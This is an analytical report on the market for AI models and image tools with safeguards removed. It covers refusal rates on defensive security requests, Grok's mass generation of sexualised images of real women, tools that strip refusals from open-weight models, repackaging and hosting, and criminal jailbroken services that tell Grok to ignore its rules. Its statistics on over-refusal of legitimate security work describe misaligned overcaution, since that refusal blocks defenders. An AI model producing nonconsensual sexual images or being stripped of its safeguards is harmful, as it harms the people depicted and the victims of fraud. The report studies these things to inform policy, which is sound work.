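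*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied these home users through r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models on one's own machine. It examined 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025. Members used "uncensored" models for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. The study is good evidence that these motives exist, but it can't show how common each one is.

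Companionship overlaps with role-play and seems to be less about sex than its reputation suggests. *Me and My Bot* (2026) studied Reddit communities for users of AI companions and found that sexual role-play was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with a chatbot. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Some of these communities ban explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss sex with strangers, so the actual share of sexual use could be much higher.

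But even a minority can influence a company. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, many users felt the change as a loss, and the company reversed course. Those users were attached to a particular companion, so they had more reason to complain than someone who can take a refused question to another chatbot.

### Professional work, privacy and dislike of moralising

Security workers have a practical reason to want fewer refusals, because defending a computer system involves much of the same vocabulary as attacking one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The refusal rate across three models from 2024 was 12.2%, which includes answers too generic to be useful. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before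 an attacker can exploit them) and 34.3% for malware analysis.

Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from those requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. There is some basis for this caution, since attackers lie about their purpose, and in Hadley's terrorism test models were more compliant when the user claimed to be doing research. A model that has only the prompt can't verify such claims. But attackers who use models without safeguards don't face these refusals, as Campbell and colleagues point out.

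Privacy is another motive for running a model locally, but it rarely requires a model without safeguards. Members of r/LocalLLaMA described keeping code and personal data away from AI companies, and one used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' privacy. Others were tired of hosted models changing without notice, or wanted to experiment without paying for every request. An unaltered open-weight model on a laptop would serve all these purposes, so counting everyone who runs a model at home would exaggerate the demand for models that do not refuse.

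Some people object to the refusals themselves. Lee and colleagues quote a forum member who compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut", and others called the filters of proprietary models paternalistic. The wish to get past refusals also extends beyond enthusiasts. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 900 people in which 28% said they had deliberately tried to get round a chatbot's limits. Their motives included entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting information the chatbot had refused, each applying to 13–14% of the whole sample. Trying a trick once takes much less commitment than installing a different model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on casual interest than to a count of customers.

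### Crime

Criminals are also part of the market, but their share is hard to measure. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking, and experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. The listings don't show how many people use the models or how much damage they do, but they suggest that even on criminal forums, some of the demand is for erotic role-play.

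The definition of malicious use also affects these numbers. Lin and colleagues treat sexual role-play as one of four types of cybercriminal activity, so their counts of malicious services can't be read as counts of fraud or hacking. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) classes 25% of 1,643 applications built on safety-modified models as explicitly malicious, but this is a share of software projects rather than users.

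### The case for permissive text models and the main objection

Defenders of permissive models can use this evidence to make a good case. Most of the recorded demand is for games, stories and companionship, which adults can generally enjoy without harming anyone. Refusals often block innocent requests and sometimes obstruct people who are protecting others, as in the security competition. A novelist writing about abuse may also have good reason to keep drafts off a company's servers. If adults may write whatever fiction they like with a word processor, it isn't obvious why a program that helps them write should be more restrictive.

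The main objection to such models is that one that writes anything for a novelist will probably write a phishing email for a scammer too. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) describes a role-play site whose founder started it because Character.AI, a mainstream rival, restricted what users could do, a complaint many role-players share. The site offered thousands of characters, but its most popular scenarios were text depictions of child sexual abuse, and the founder said nobody moderated the prompts behind them.

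Customer feedback won't separate the groups either, since Zheng's participants preferred full compliance with either motive. Even if a large majority of its users are harmless, a product could still do more harm than good, because one fraudster can send phishing emails to thousands of people.

The disagreement is therefore about whether legitimate users need a model that refuses nothing. People who use models for fiction mostly don't. Much role-play already takes place on ordinary models, and a developer could allow dark or erotic stories about adults while still blocking malware. García-Ferrero and colleagues removed a Chinese model's political refusals while leaving its safety refusals in place, which shows that fairly selective changes are possible.

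Security work is a harder case, because a defender studying an attack and a criminal planning one may need the same answer. The operator of a hosted model could check customers' identities and give approved defenders wider access, but a publisher can't enforce such a check once people have downloaded the model. Some legitimate users would be worse off without safety-modified models, but they are a much smaller group than the people who enjoy role-play or run a model at home.

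### The size of the market

The market for safety-modified text models is small compared with mainstream AI use. Thousands of these models together had only slightly more downloads than one ordinary model, and they were almost absent from a marketplace offering hundreds of models. The known paid services are small too. One role-play service that Lin and colleagues describe reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, it would earn about $3.4 million a year. The role-play site in Weiss and Sternlicht's report had annualised revenue of just over $1 million, equivalent to about 17,000 subscribers at its lowest price of $5 a month. Its founder was prompted to start it by Character.AI, a more restricted service that was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $5 billion.

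Demand for text with fewer restrictions, rather than none, is much larger. If open-weight models handle a third of OpenRouter's tokens and role-play is 52% of that, role-play on open models accounts for about 17% of all OpenRouter tokens. If adult content makes up the same share of role-play on open models as on all models, it accounts for a little under 3% of the total. These percentages do not directly measure demand for missing safeguards, and they do not apply to AI use in general because OpenRouter attracts developers and enthusiasts. But they suggest that a mainstream developer could win over many of these customers by relaxing its rules on fiction while keeping its safeguards against fraud, malware and weapons.

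## Demand for image tools that lack consent filters

A consent check in an image tool protects the person pictured, so customers who want a sexualised picture of someone who hasn't agreed to it have a reason to look for a tool without a check. They can find one on model hosts and in app stores, and for a few weeks in the winter of 2025–26 they could also find one on a large social network.

### Downloadable models of real people

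People who download an open-weight image generator can run it without the filters that hosted ones often have. They can also get a better likeness of a person by using a variant, a version of the model with extra training on photographs of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted these variants, starting with all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a host where uploaders tag their models by subject. People downloaded these models 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and about the end of 2024.

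Hawkins and colleagues based their finding that 96% of such models depict women on a second, smaller search. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open-weight image generators. After removing copies and models that hardly anyone used, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people. All but around 200 of these were on Civitai. Among those on Civitai, the models of women received more than 98% of the downloads.

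Demand is spread across models of many different people. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models had about 1.4 million downloads between them, less than a tenth of the total, so removing them would not have affected most downloads. Some of the people depicted were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Supply is more concentrated. About 2,800 accounts uploaded all the models, and one account uploaded 975 of them. Users tipped roughly $1,500 in total, or about four cents per model, so tips can't have been the motive for most uploaders.

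The number of downloads that led to sexual images is harder to estimate. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and relied on the models' tags. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had an explicit tag such as "nude". These figures are probably too low, because Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. The site's rules did not clearly prohibit the models themselves, as long as the sample pictures were decent. The models can also make harmless images, such as birthday cards, but there would probably be far more models of men if fan art and satire were the main uses.

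The 15 million downloads don't show how many sexual images people made, because many downloads may never have been used to make one and a single download can be used to make thousands. The study also did not cover privately shared models, and it ended before Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025.

Some people who want images made without the subject's consent don't run a model themselves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the forum 4chan where users post requests and others make the images for them. One person who downloads a model can therefore make images for many others.

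### Apps that can undress people

Apps require less skill than downloadable models. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that 64 apps could undress women in photographs. Google Play had 55 of them and Apple's App Store had 47, with 38 in both. The group, which investigates technology companies, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared.

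The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, so the tests would harm nobody, and asked the apps to remove the clothes. With face-swap apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body. They used only free features, and if an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

The Tech Transparency Project chose apps more systematically for *Dangerous by Design*, published in April. Using new accounts, it entered seven search terms in each store and tested the top ten results for each term, including any adverts among them.

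| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Searches plus CNBC's list | Top ten results for seven terms |
| Google Play | 55 apps | 20 of 49 apps |
| Apple's App Store | 47 apps | 18 of 46 apps |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 |
| Removed by Apple | 28 | 15 |

The download and revenue figures are estimates by AppMagic, an app analytics firm. Because the two studies used different lists of apps, the lower download total in April doesn't mean demand had fallen. The removal figures date from when each report came out, while Google was still reviewing apps. Apple gave the January figure of 28, but the researchers counted 27.

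Both download totals greatly overstate how many people wanted to undress someone. Many of the apps also make talking avatars, dance videos or joke face swaps, and the totals include everyone who installed them for any purpose. One app for trying on outfits, which would also show a nude picture after a warning, had more than 10 million downloads. Another, which had a template that removed a person's clothes with one tap, had just over 10,000. The January total would imply about 7 million such users if one download in a hundred led to undressing, and 70 million if one in ten did. Neither report has data that would show the actual proportion.

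In the earlier two-provider example, the permissive provider's commercial gain grew in proportion to the share of requests that were risky. That share is close to 100% for a dedicated nudification tool, but could be much lower, or almost zero, for a general photo app.

The researchers also defined undressing broadly, counting apps that could put a woman in a bikini as well as those that could make her look naked. One companion app blocked a request for a topless picture but produced one in a bikini, and its developer argued that swimwear isn't sexual content. That argument is reasonable for a holiday photo, but less so when a stranger makes the picture to humiliate someone.

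Adverts are better evidence that developers see a market here. The Tech Transparency Project found that in three of the seven Apple searches in April, the top result was an advert for an app that could undress people. Developers bid for these places, and one of the three searches was for "deepfake". A developer wouldn't normally pay to reach people searching for that term unless some were likely to become customers. The stores also benefit, since they take up to 30% of in-app purchases. On $117 million of revenue, that would be as much as $35 million, although much of the revenue presumably came from other features.

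Developers did not always leave out the safeguard as a deliberate commercial choice. The Polish developer of the outfit app told the Tech Transparency Project that the app should not behave that way, and released an Android update with stronger checks the same day. Two apps from the January study no longer produced nudity in April, but still produced bikini pictures. The quick repairs suggest that cost was not the main obstacle, at least for these developers, and that some had little reason to look for the problem until someone complained.

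### What happened with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app and on Musk's social network, X, where people can send it requests in public. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. Users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

Grok's safeguard had been weak for months before the surge, so this is not a clean natural experiment in what happens when a widely used product suddenly offers something its rivals block. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. In December it became easier to ask, and many more people learned that they could. The lack of a safeguard may not have been an oversight. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk complained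 about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools at a meeting before the surge.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated a total of 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images and, with the help of AI, classed 65% of the sample as sexualised.

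The two estimates are closer than they seem, because the Center's covers two more days and includes men and children. Its figure for women alone was just under 2 million. A third count, in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, or about 160,000 a day, compared with 200,000 a day in the New York Times' estimate. None of these is an exact count of abuse, because some of the images may have shown invented people or users who had uploaded photos of themselves.

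They also cover only what Grok posted publicly. In February, an xAI executive said the company had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, or about 200 million a day. That is nearly 500 times the daily rate of public images in the Center's study, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those images were sexual.

The limits came in stages. On 9 January, X restricted image requests to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. The Star reports that non-subscribers could still edit images even on X. Paying also doesn't show that the person in the photo has consented. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women whose pictures users had altered, called the restriction "a money grab" and told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified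 users.

Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Grok's public account stopped producing such images, but reporters found in February that the chatbot still produced them on request. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own app now blocked attempts to undress women. Another company's app that used Grok to make its pictures did not block them. Its developer said it had no idea that Grok could produce such content, and its customers wouldn't necessarily have recognised the product as Grok.

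### Did the episode bring Grok more users?

Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from December to January, but sources differ on the figures from the research firm Apptopia. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives a rise from 14% to 17.8%. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026), which first reported the rise, and Apptopia's own brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), both give 12.0% and 15.2%.

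The two series almost certainly come from the same data. In January, the Reuters shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, apart from rounding. In Apptopia's brief, the three add up to 85.7%, with the rest going to smaller apps. Grok's 15.2% is 17.7% of that smaller total, nearly the same as the Reuters figure, and the shares of ChatGPT and Gemini convert in the same way. The lower series is more useful because it includes more of Grok's competitors. It shows the following shares of daily US users:

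| Month | Grok's share |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12.0% |
| January 2026 | 15.2% |
| February 2026 | 15.3% |
| March 2026 | 13.5% |
| May 2026 | 10.6% |
| June 2026 | 8.7% |

The September, February and March figures are from the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and the last two are from the July edition, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). By July, Apptopia had added Meta AI to the comparison, which lowers every other app's share, but Grok's daily US users also fell by 28% between April and June.

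Kantrowitz reports that Grok's daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* cites another analytics firm, Sensor Tower, which found that average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. New phones and holidays might explain some of the increase, but they would help other chatbots too, so they are less likely to explain Grok's higher market share.

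Grok's share may already have been growing before January. If it rose from 8% in September to 12% in December, it was gaining about 1.3 points a month, and January's gain of 3.2 points was about two points above that trend. However, the March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share at 12% in August, which would mean no net growth between August and December. The earlier trend could therefore account for between none and about two-fifths of January's rise.

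New models also attract users. Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025) reports that Grok 3's release in February 2025 brought over a million App Store downloads in less than a week. US downloads rose by 16.6% in August 2026, when xAI released Grok 4.6, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). The new product in late December was the photo-editing feature itself, so some people may have come for ordinary edits. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. That would help explain the long rise, but not why the increase was so large in January, unless the promotion also changed.

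Publicity is the hardest explanation to rule out. Millions of people learned what Grok could do from news of the scandal, and some will have installed it out of curiosity or to check the reports. A chatbot can also grow quickly during a controversy that has nothing to do with missing safeguards. Claude's share of daily US users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, shortly after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although Apptopia attributed Claude's February growth mainly to better products and advertising. The restriction on X may also have increased Grok's downloads, if people who didn't want to pay switched to the free app.

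Grok's users were 82% male, but this is weak evidence of demand for sexual images, since Claude's users were 78% male.

Grok's later decline also doesn't show what happens when the safeguard returns. Its share held steady in February, after the limits were introduced, but the chatbot was still generating images that undressed people, so that month is a weak test of the safeguard's effect. Downloads fell by 13% in March, and Apptopia recorded no monthly rise in US downloads between January and August. But Claude was attracting new users during this period, and xAI ended free image generation in March, according to JFeed (2026). Either change could have reduced Grok's appeal, even if a consent check had little effect.

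App figures leave out people who used Grok inside X, where the public images appeared. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) gives the owner's count of people using Grok features. That count, which could include someone who used X to undress a classmate but never used the app, rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million in March, even as the app began to lose market share.

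The image counts are therefore much better evidence of demand than the market shares. They show that people will make huge numbers of requests when undressing someone in an image is free and takes one message. The market shares are compatible with a temporary gain of a few points, but they can't show how much of it came from the missing safeguard. The scandal didn't immediately drive users away, since Grok gained share in the month when governments condemned it. Usage figures alone would have given xAI little reason to change course.

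### Why customer satisfaction misses the harm

In Pasch's study, the people who received refusals could vote against them, but a person whose photograph is altered has no say in whether the tool should have refused. The more convincing a nudification tool's picture is, the more satisfied the customer is likely to be, and the more the picture can harm the person it shows.

Revenue is no better as a measure. One app in the January study let people make up to four free videos a day if they watched adverts. A teenager could use it to humiliate several classmates while bringing in almost no revenue, whereas an adult who paid $70 a year for a similar app might only ever edit pictures of himself.

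Sexual image tools also have legitimate customers. Adults may want to edit pictures of themselves, make pictures of a partner who has agreed, or create people who don't exist. A tool can serve them without undressing people who haven't consented. Musk said that Grok's adult settings in the US would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", which at least in principle allows nudity without allowing the use of a real person's likeness.

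The consent of the person depicted separates an acceptable image request from a harmful one, even if the two pictures look alike. Security work is different, because an attacker and a defender may need exactly the same text. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject has agreed, and a user can lie about it. A company could ask for proof, or block sexual edits of anyone who looks real. Either check would inconvenience some consenting adults, but that is less serious than the loss of control over their own likeness that other people could suffer without it.

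To measure the harm, researchers have to ask the people who might be in the pictures. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of US high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Rumours can inflate such a figure, since many students may have heard about the same picture. Surveys of victims undercount, because people can't report pictures they don't know exist.

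## How safety-modified models are made, copied and sold

Several people usually handle a safety-modified model before anyone chats with it. A developer publishes the original weights, and a modifier alters them. A repackager then converts the altered model into a format that runs on ordinary computers, a host stores the files, and someone may build an application around them. Most of these people work separately, and many earn nothing.

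10a Labs searched Hugging Face for safety-modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. GPT-5 alone sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions by hand or measured its error rate. It rejected 30% of the results as false matches, so mistakes in either direction could change the totals noticeably. The growth in the number of these models is probably real, since Hugging Face's own listings also show it. WYSU reported that the site listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

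### Developers and modifiers

Developers pay to train their models but earn nothing directly when someone alters one and runs it on a laptop. About 57% of the altered models that 10a Labs found began as Western models, most often Meta's Llama, and 38% began as Chinese ones, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs thinks modifiers choose Qwen because it is widely used rather than because they prefer Chinese models. Any developer whose open-weight models become popular can therefore expect people to alter them.

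At least 1,055 accounts had published an original safety-modified model, and 61% of them published only one. Just 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Some of the people involved have political reasons. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models will "lock in power structures forever". The developer is also working to keep the tool available in case hosts take altered models down.

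Removing safeguards has also become easier. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month, but 10a Labs attributes only a little over half of the early 2026 models to the tool. If the rest came from other methods, those produced roughly 155 models a month, which is still more than the earlier 89, so easier removal may not explain the whole increase. This split is rough because a fifth of all originals carry no information about how they were made.

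### Repackagers

A model's original files are often too large for a home computer, so repackagers shrink them by storing each parameter less precisely, with some loss of quality. A model with 24 billion parameters takes up about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 12 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compression doesn't restore the model's refusals. Lin and colleagues found that three-quarters of the models they counted as "uncensored" on Hugging Face were compressed versions of other models, though they defined the term more broadly than 10a Labs did.

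Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies in 10a Labs' data, and the largest made 36%. The smallest of the three describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so two groups may have made more than half of the copies.

The largest repackager doesn't appear to make money from this. In sin2piusc's *Info*, a public thread on Hugging Face, a user asked how anyone could profit from converting 5,401 models. The repackager replied that the service was essentially free and had begun because nobody else was making the converted files. Another user, who said they were lending hardware, confirmed that the repackager did the work unpaid in spare time. Both were describing their own project, but neither was trying to sell anything.

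It isn't clear how much of this work involves safety-modified models. 10a Labs reports that they make up 80% of the largest repackager's output. It counted 2,905 safety-modified copies from that account, which would put the total at about 3,600 models, but the thread mentions 5,401. The figures for the smallest of the three accounts are also inconsistent. 10a Labs reports that 6% of that account's models are safety-modified, but 364 copies out of more than 26,000 models is about 1.4%. If these repackagers convert almost any model people might want to run at home, safety-modified models benefit from a service that mostly helps ordinary users.

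The number of copies is also a poor measure of how many people use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that compressed versions account for only about 4% of all downloads on Hugging Face. The share may be higher for safety-modified models, because people who run models at home are more likely to need a compressed file.

### Why deleting an original leaves the supply intact

If a host deletes the modifier's page, the repackaged copies stay online under other accounts, and they work without the original. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other hosts. Smaller hosts often copy models from Hugging Face to offer users a wider choice, so a model can spread to a new site without its modifier doing anything.

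Suppose a host has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each public version of a model, independently of the others. It would have a 73% chance of deleting every version if there were an original and two copies. With the original and nine copies, the chance falls to 35%. These figures exclude private copies, which someone could upload again.

The most sought-after models tend to be widely copied. In 10a Labs' data, other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 original models, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two. Deletion may therefore work for an obscure model that nobody has copied, but it is least effective for the models in greatest demand.

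Removing a repackager could affect more of the supply, because a few accounts do much of the copying, but repackagers may not be hard to replace. When the user in the Hugging Face thread said they wanted the largest repackager's job, the answer was "You can have that job any time, I don't have a monopoly." The account that made 11% of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's 936 conversions persist elsewhere, but doesn't give a count. Even if they had all vanished, someone else could convert the originals again.

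### Applications built on the models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used a safety-modified model, recommended one or had one as the default. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and another 16% were for document processing. At least 110 mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a model without installing it.

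The classifier labelled 411 applications, or 25%, explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the missing safeguards. It labelled the rest ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure for a smaller and earlier set of 229 GitHub applications. Two security professionals reviewed the projects by hand and classed only 14, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that Lin and colleagues label "not safe for work", including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Malicious projects may have become more common since then, but the gap could also come from different samples and definitions, or from classifier errors, so the 25% figure is uncertain. Few of the projects in 10a Labs' data seem to be popular, as they average about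 seven stars each, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

The number of applications grew with ease of installation more than with the number of models. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models, and coincided with improvements to a registry that lets developers install a model with a single command. About 43% of the applications mention this registry in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of safety-modified models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs thinks is mainly because the registry offers it by default.

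The timing doesn't prove the registry caused the growth, because AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025, which would have made small applications of every kind quicker to write. But developers had thousands of other models to choose from, so the supply of models alone doesn't easily explain why they preferred one easily installed family.

### Where the money enters

Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, paid the creator of that same popular model family to make a safety-modified version of Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The new version's weights are public, and repackagers made 73 copies of it. On GitHub, 77 projects use either this model or Venice.ai's programming interface. At least one imitates WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023 whose name many later sellers have borrowed.

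Venice.ai can't charge for copies that other people run, but each copy advertises the company because its name is in the model's title. Venice.ai and Dolphin, the modifier, worked together again on a model for role-play. According to Dolphin's description of that model, *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, another company supplied the computers for training, and Venice.ai made the model the default for all its users. A modifier can therefore gain hardware and a large audience as well as a fee.

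Customers who don't want to run the first model themselves can pay for each request. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists a price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. OpenRouter's *Mistral* (2025) lists the unaltered Mistral model at $0.05 and $0.08. Sending a million tokens and receiving a million would cost $1.10 with the altered model, more than eight times the $0.13 for the unaltered one.

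The missing refusals probably account for only part of that markup. The altered model can also handle about four times as much text at once, and only one provider offers it on OpenRouter. Other companies could download the weights and undercut that provider, so the lack of competitors may mean the market is too small to attract them. Google Cloud, by contrast, lists a "Cyber Permissive" version of its Gemini 4 Argon model at the same price as the standard version. From December 2026, both cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

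Other companies build services on models they did not commission or alter. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran safety-modified or otherwise unrestricted models. Of these, 19 charged a subscription, 18 sold credits and 15 were free. Almost half of the sites used models whose licences prohibit commercial use, so the models' makers may not have shared in the revenue.

One of these sites was the role-play service with over 14,000 active users. Its revenue may be far below the $3.4 million a year it would earn if all of them paid, because Lin and colleagues found only 183 accounts whose users said they had paid. At the lowest subscription price, 183 customers would bring in about $44,000 a year.

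Criminal services use the same supply of models. Lin and colleagues found 32 forum listings, most of which advertised applications, including some that are also available on the open web. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a newer service that the security company Sophos found in August 2026. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was a version of Qwen.

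Some criminal sellers jailbreak an ordinary model instead of using a safety-modified one. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers a study by the security company Cato Networks, which found one subscription service that passed requests to Grok along with instructions to ignore its rules. xAI could shut down that seller's access. Another service in the study ran on one of Mistral's open-weight models, so Mistral could not do the same.

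### What buyers pay for when the weights are free

| Product | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Safety-modified model to run at home | Free |
| Venice.ai, free plan | $0 for 10 text prompts a day |
| Venice.ai, paid plans | $18, $68 or $200 a month |
| Role-play service in Lin and colleagues' study | $19.99 to $99.99 a month |
| Criminal services in The Record's report, 2025 | €60 to €100 a month |
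| WormGPT 4, late 2025 | $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access |
| Service found by Sophos, 2026 | $22 to $75 a month |
| Resold account meant for verified security workers, 2026 | $140 to $600 |

The Venice.ai prices come from Datawallet's *Venice AI Explained*, which describes the free plan, and the price tracker CostBench (2026). The free plan already includes "uncensored access", so customers who upgrade are mainly paying for more use and better models. In *Don't charge extra credits for Text Models on Pro Plan*, one subscriber praised the service for its privacy and "Uncensored nature", but complained that some text models now cost extra. The role-play service's more expensive plans similarly give access to more powerful models such as GPT-4, which have more safeguards than the altered models it offers. On both services, the missing safeguards may attract customers, but the higher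 prices are for better models and more use.

Customers also pay for convenience. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough to remove a model's safeguards. A machine that can do that can generally run the modified model too. The laptop costs as much as 22 months of Venice.ai's cheapest paid plan or eight months of WormGPT 4, and most customers already own a computer. But a small model on a cheap laptop gives weaker answers than a large model on a company's servers, and someone has to set it up.

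Some buyers may also not know what they are getting. The role-play service renamed its two altered models, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide that the models were freely available. If Sophos is right about the forum service, its customers are paying up to $75 a month for a version of a model they could download for free.

Criminals have another reason to pay, because the operator of a hosted model can block a jailbreak at any time. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that many forum users cared more about reliability, privacy and control than about the most capable model. They were increasingly turning to altered open-weight models, even though they knew these were weaker.

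Advertised prices for criminal services seem to be falling. The Record's range for 2025 was equivalent to $70 to $127 a month, whereas ReliaQuest found a copy of WormGPT on sale for $15 or $50 a month. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a free competitor to WormGPT 4 that claimed more than 500 registered users. Free alternatives are likely to push prices down, but the evidence for a fall is a handful of adverts for different products, and nobody knows how many people paid the full price. The service that Sophos found even advertised lower prices on its own website than on the forum. Lifetime access to WormGPT 4 costs less than five months on its monthly plan, which suggests that the seller doesn't expect many customers to stay for long.

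The resold accounts are more expensive because they offer criminals a strong model with fewer restrictions, a combination that free weights can't provide. AI companies give this kind of access to approved security workers. One forum seller raised the price of such an account from $140 to $600, citing "high demand", and another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify these claims, but if they are accurate, some criminals will pay far more for a leading model with fewer refusals than for a weaker one that refuses almost nothing.

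## How sellers signal that a product is permissive

Customers can't tell from a product's price whether it will refuse a request. The earlier market example assumed that they know which provider refuses less. If only half of the people with risky requests knew, and the rest chose as though both providers followed the same rule, the permissive provider's gain would fall from 5.3 percentage points to about 2.7. The permissive provider therefore has a strong reason to tell customers that it refuses less.

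Outside criminal forums, sellers tend to choose words that buyers will understand but that also have an innocent meaning. If a seller openly offered help with fraud, its host or payment firm could drop it, and a court might treat the offer as evidence of intent.

### Names, tags and modes

The simplest signal is the word "uncensored" in a model's name, where anyone searching a model-hosting site will find it. Featherless AI, a service that runs open models for its customers, has a listing titled *Qwen3.6-27B-Ultimate-Uncensored-heretic* (2026). The listing also claims "zero refusals" and names respectable uses, such as security research. Even so, its download count rounded to zero.

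Names also affect who copies a model. 10a Labs found that one large repackager, whose account is no longer on Hugging Face, picked models by searching their names and descriptions for such keywords. A modifier who uses the expected words may therefore have their model redistributed without any extra effort.

Hosted products can use a named mode instead. When xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025, users could choose a "spicy" setting alongside "normal" and "fun". The word suggests sexual content but doesn't specify whether the people shown may be real. xAI could say that it meant invented adults, but the label also gave someone who wanted a nude image of a classmate a reason to try the setting. Google Cloud's label for a version of Gemini 4 Argon, "Cyber Permissive", is more precise because it names the field in which the model is supposed to refuse less.

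### Neutrality, privacy and professional use

Some sellers present missing safeguards as a matter of principle. Nous Research, a company that trains open-weight models, described its Hermes 4 models at launch as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". Venice.ai's help article *How is Venice different from ChatGPT, Claude, or other AI services?* calls the platform "permissionless and neutral". This language appeals to people who object to political censorship, but it is too vague for a buyer to test.

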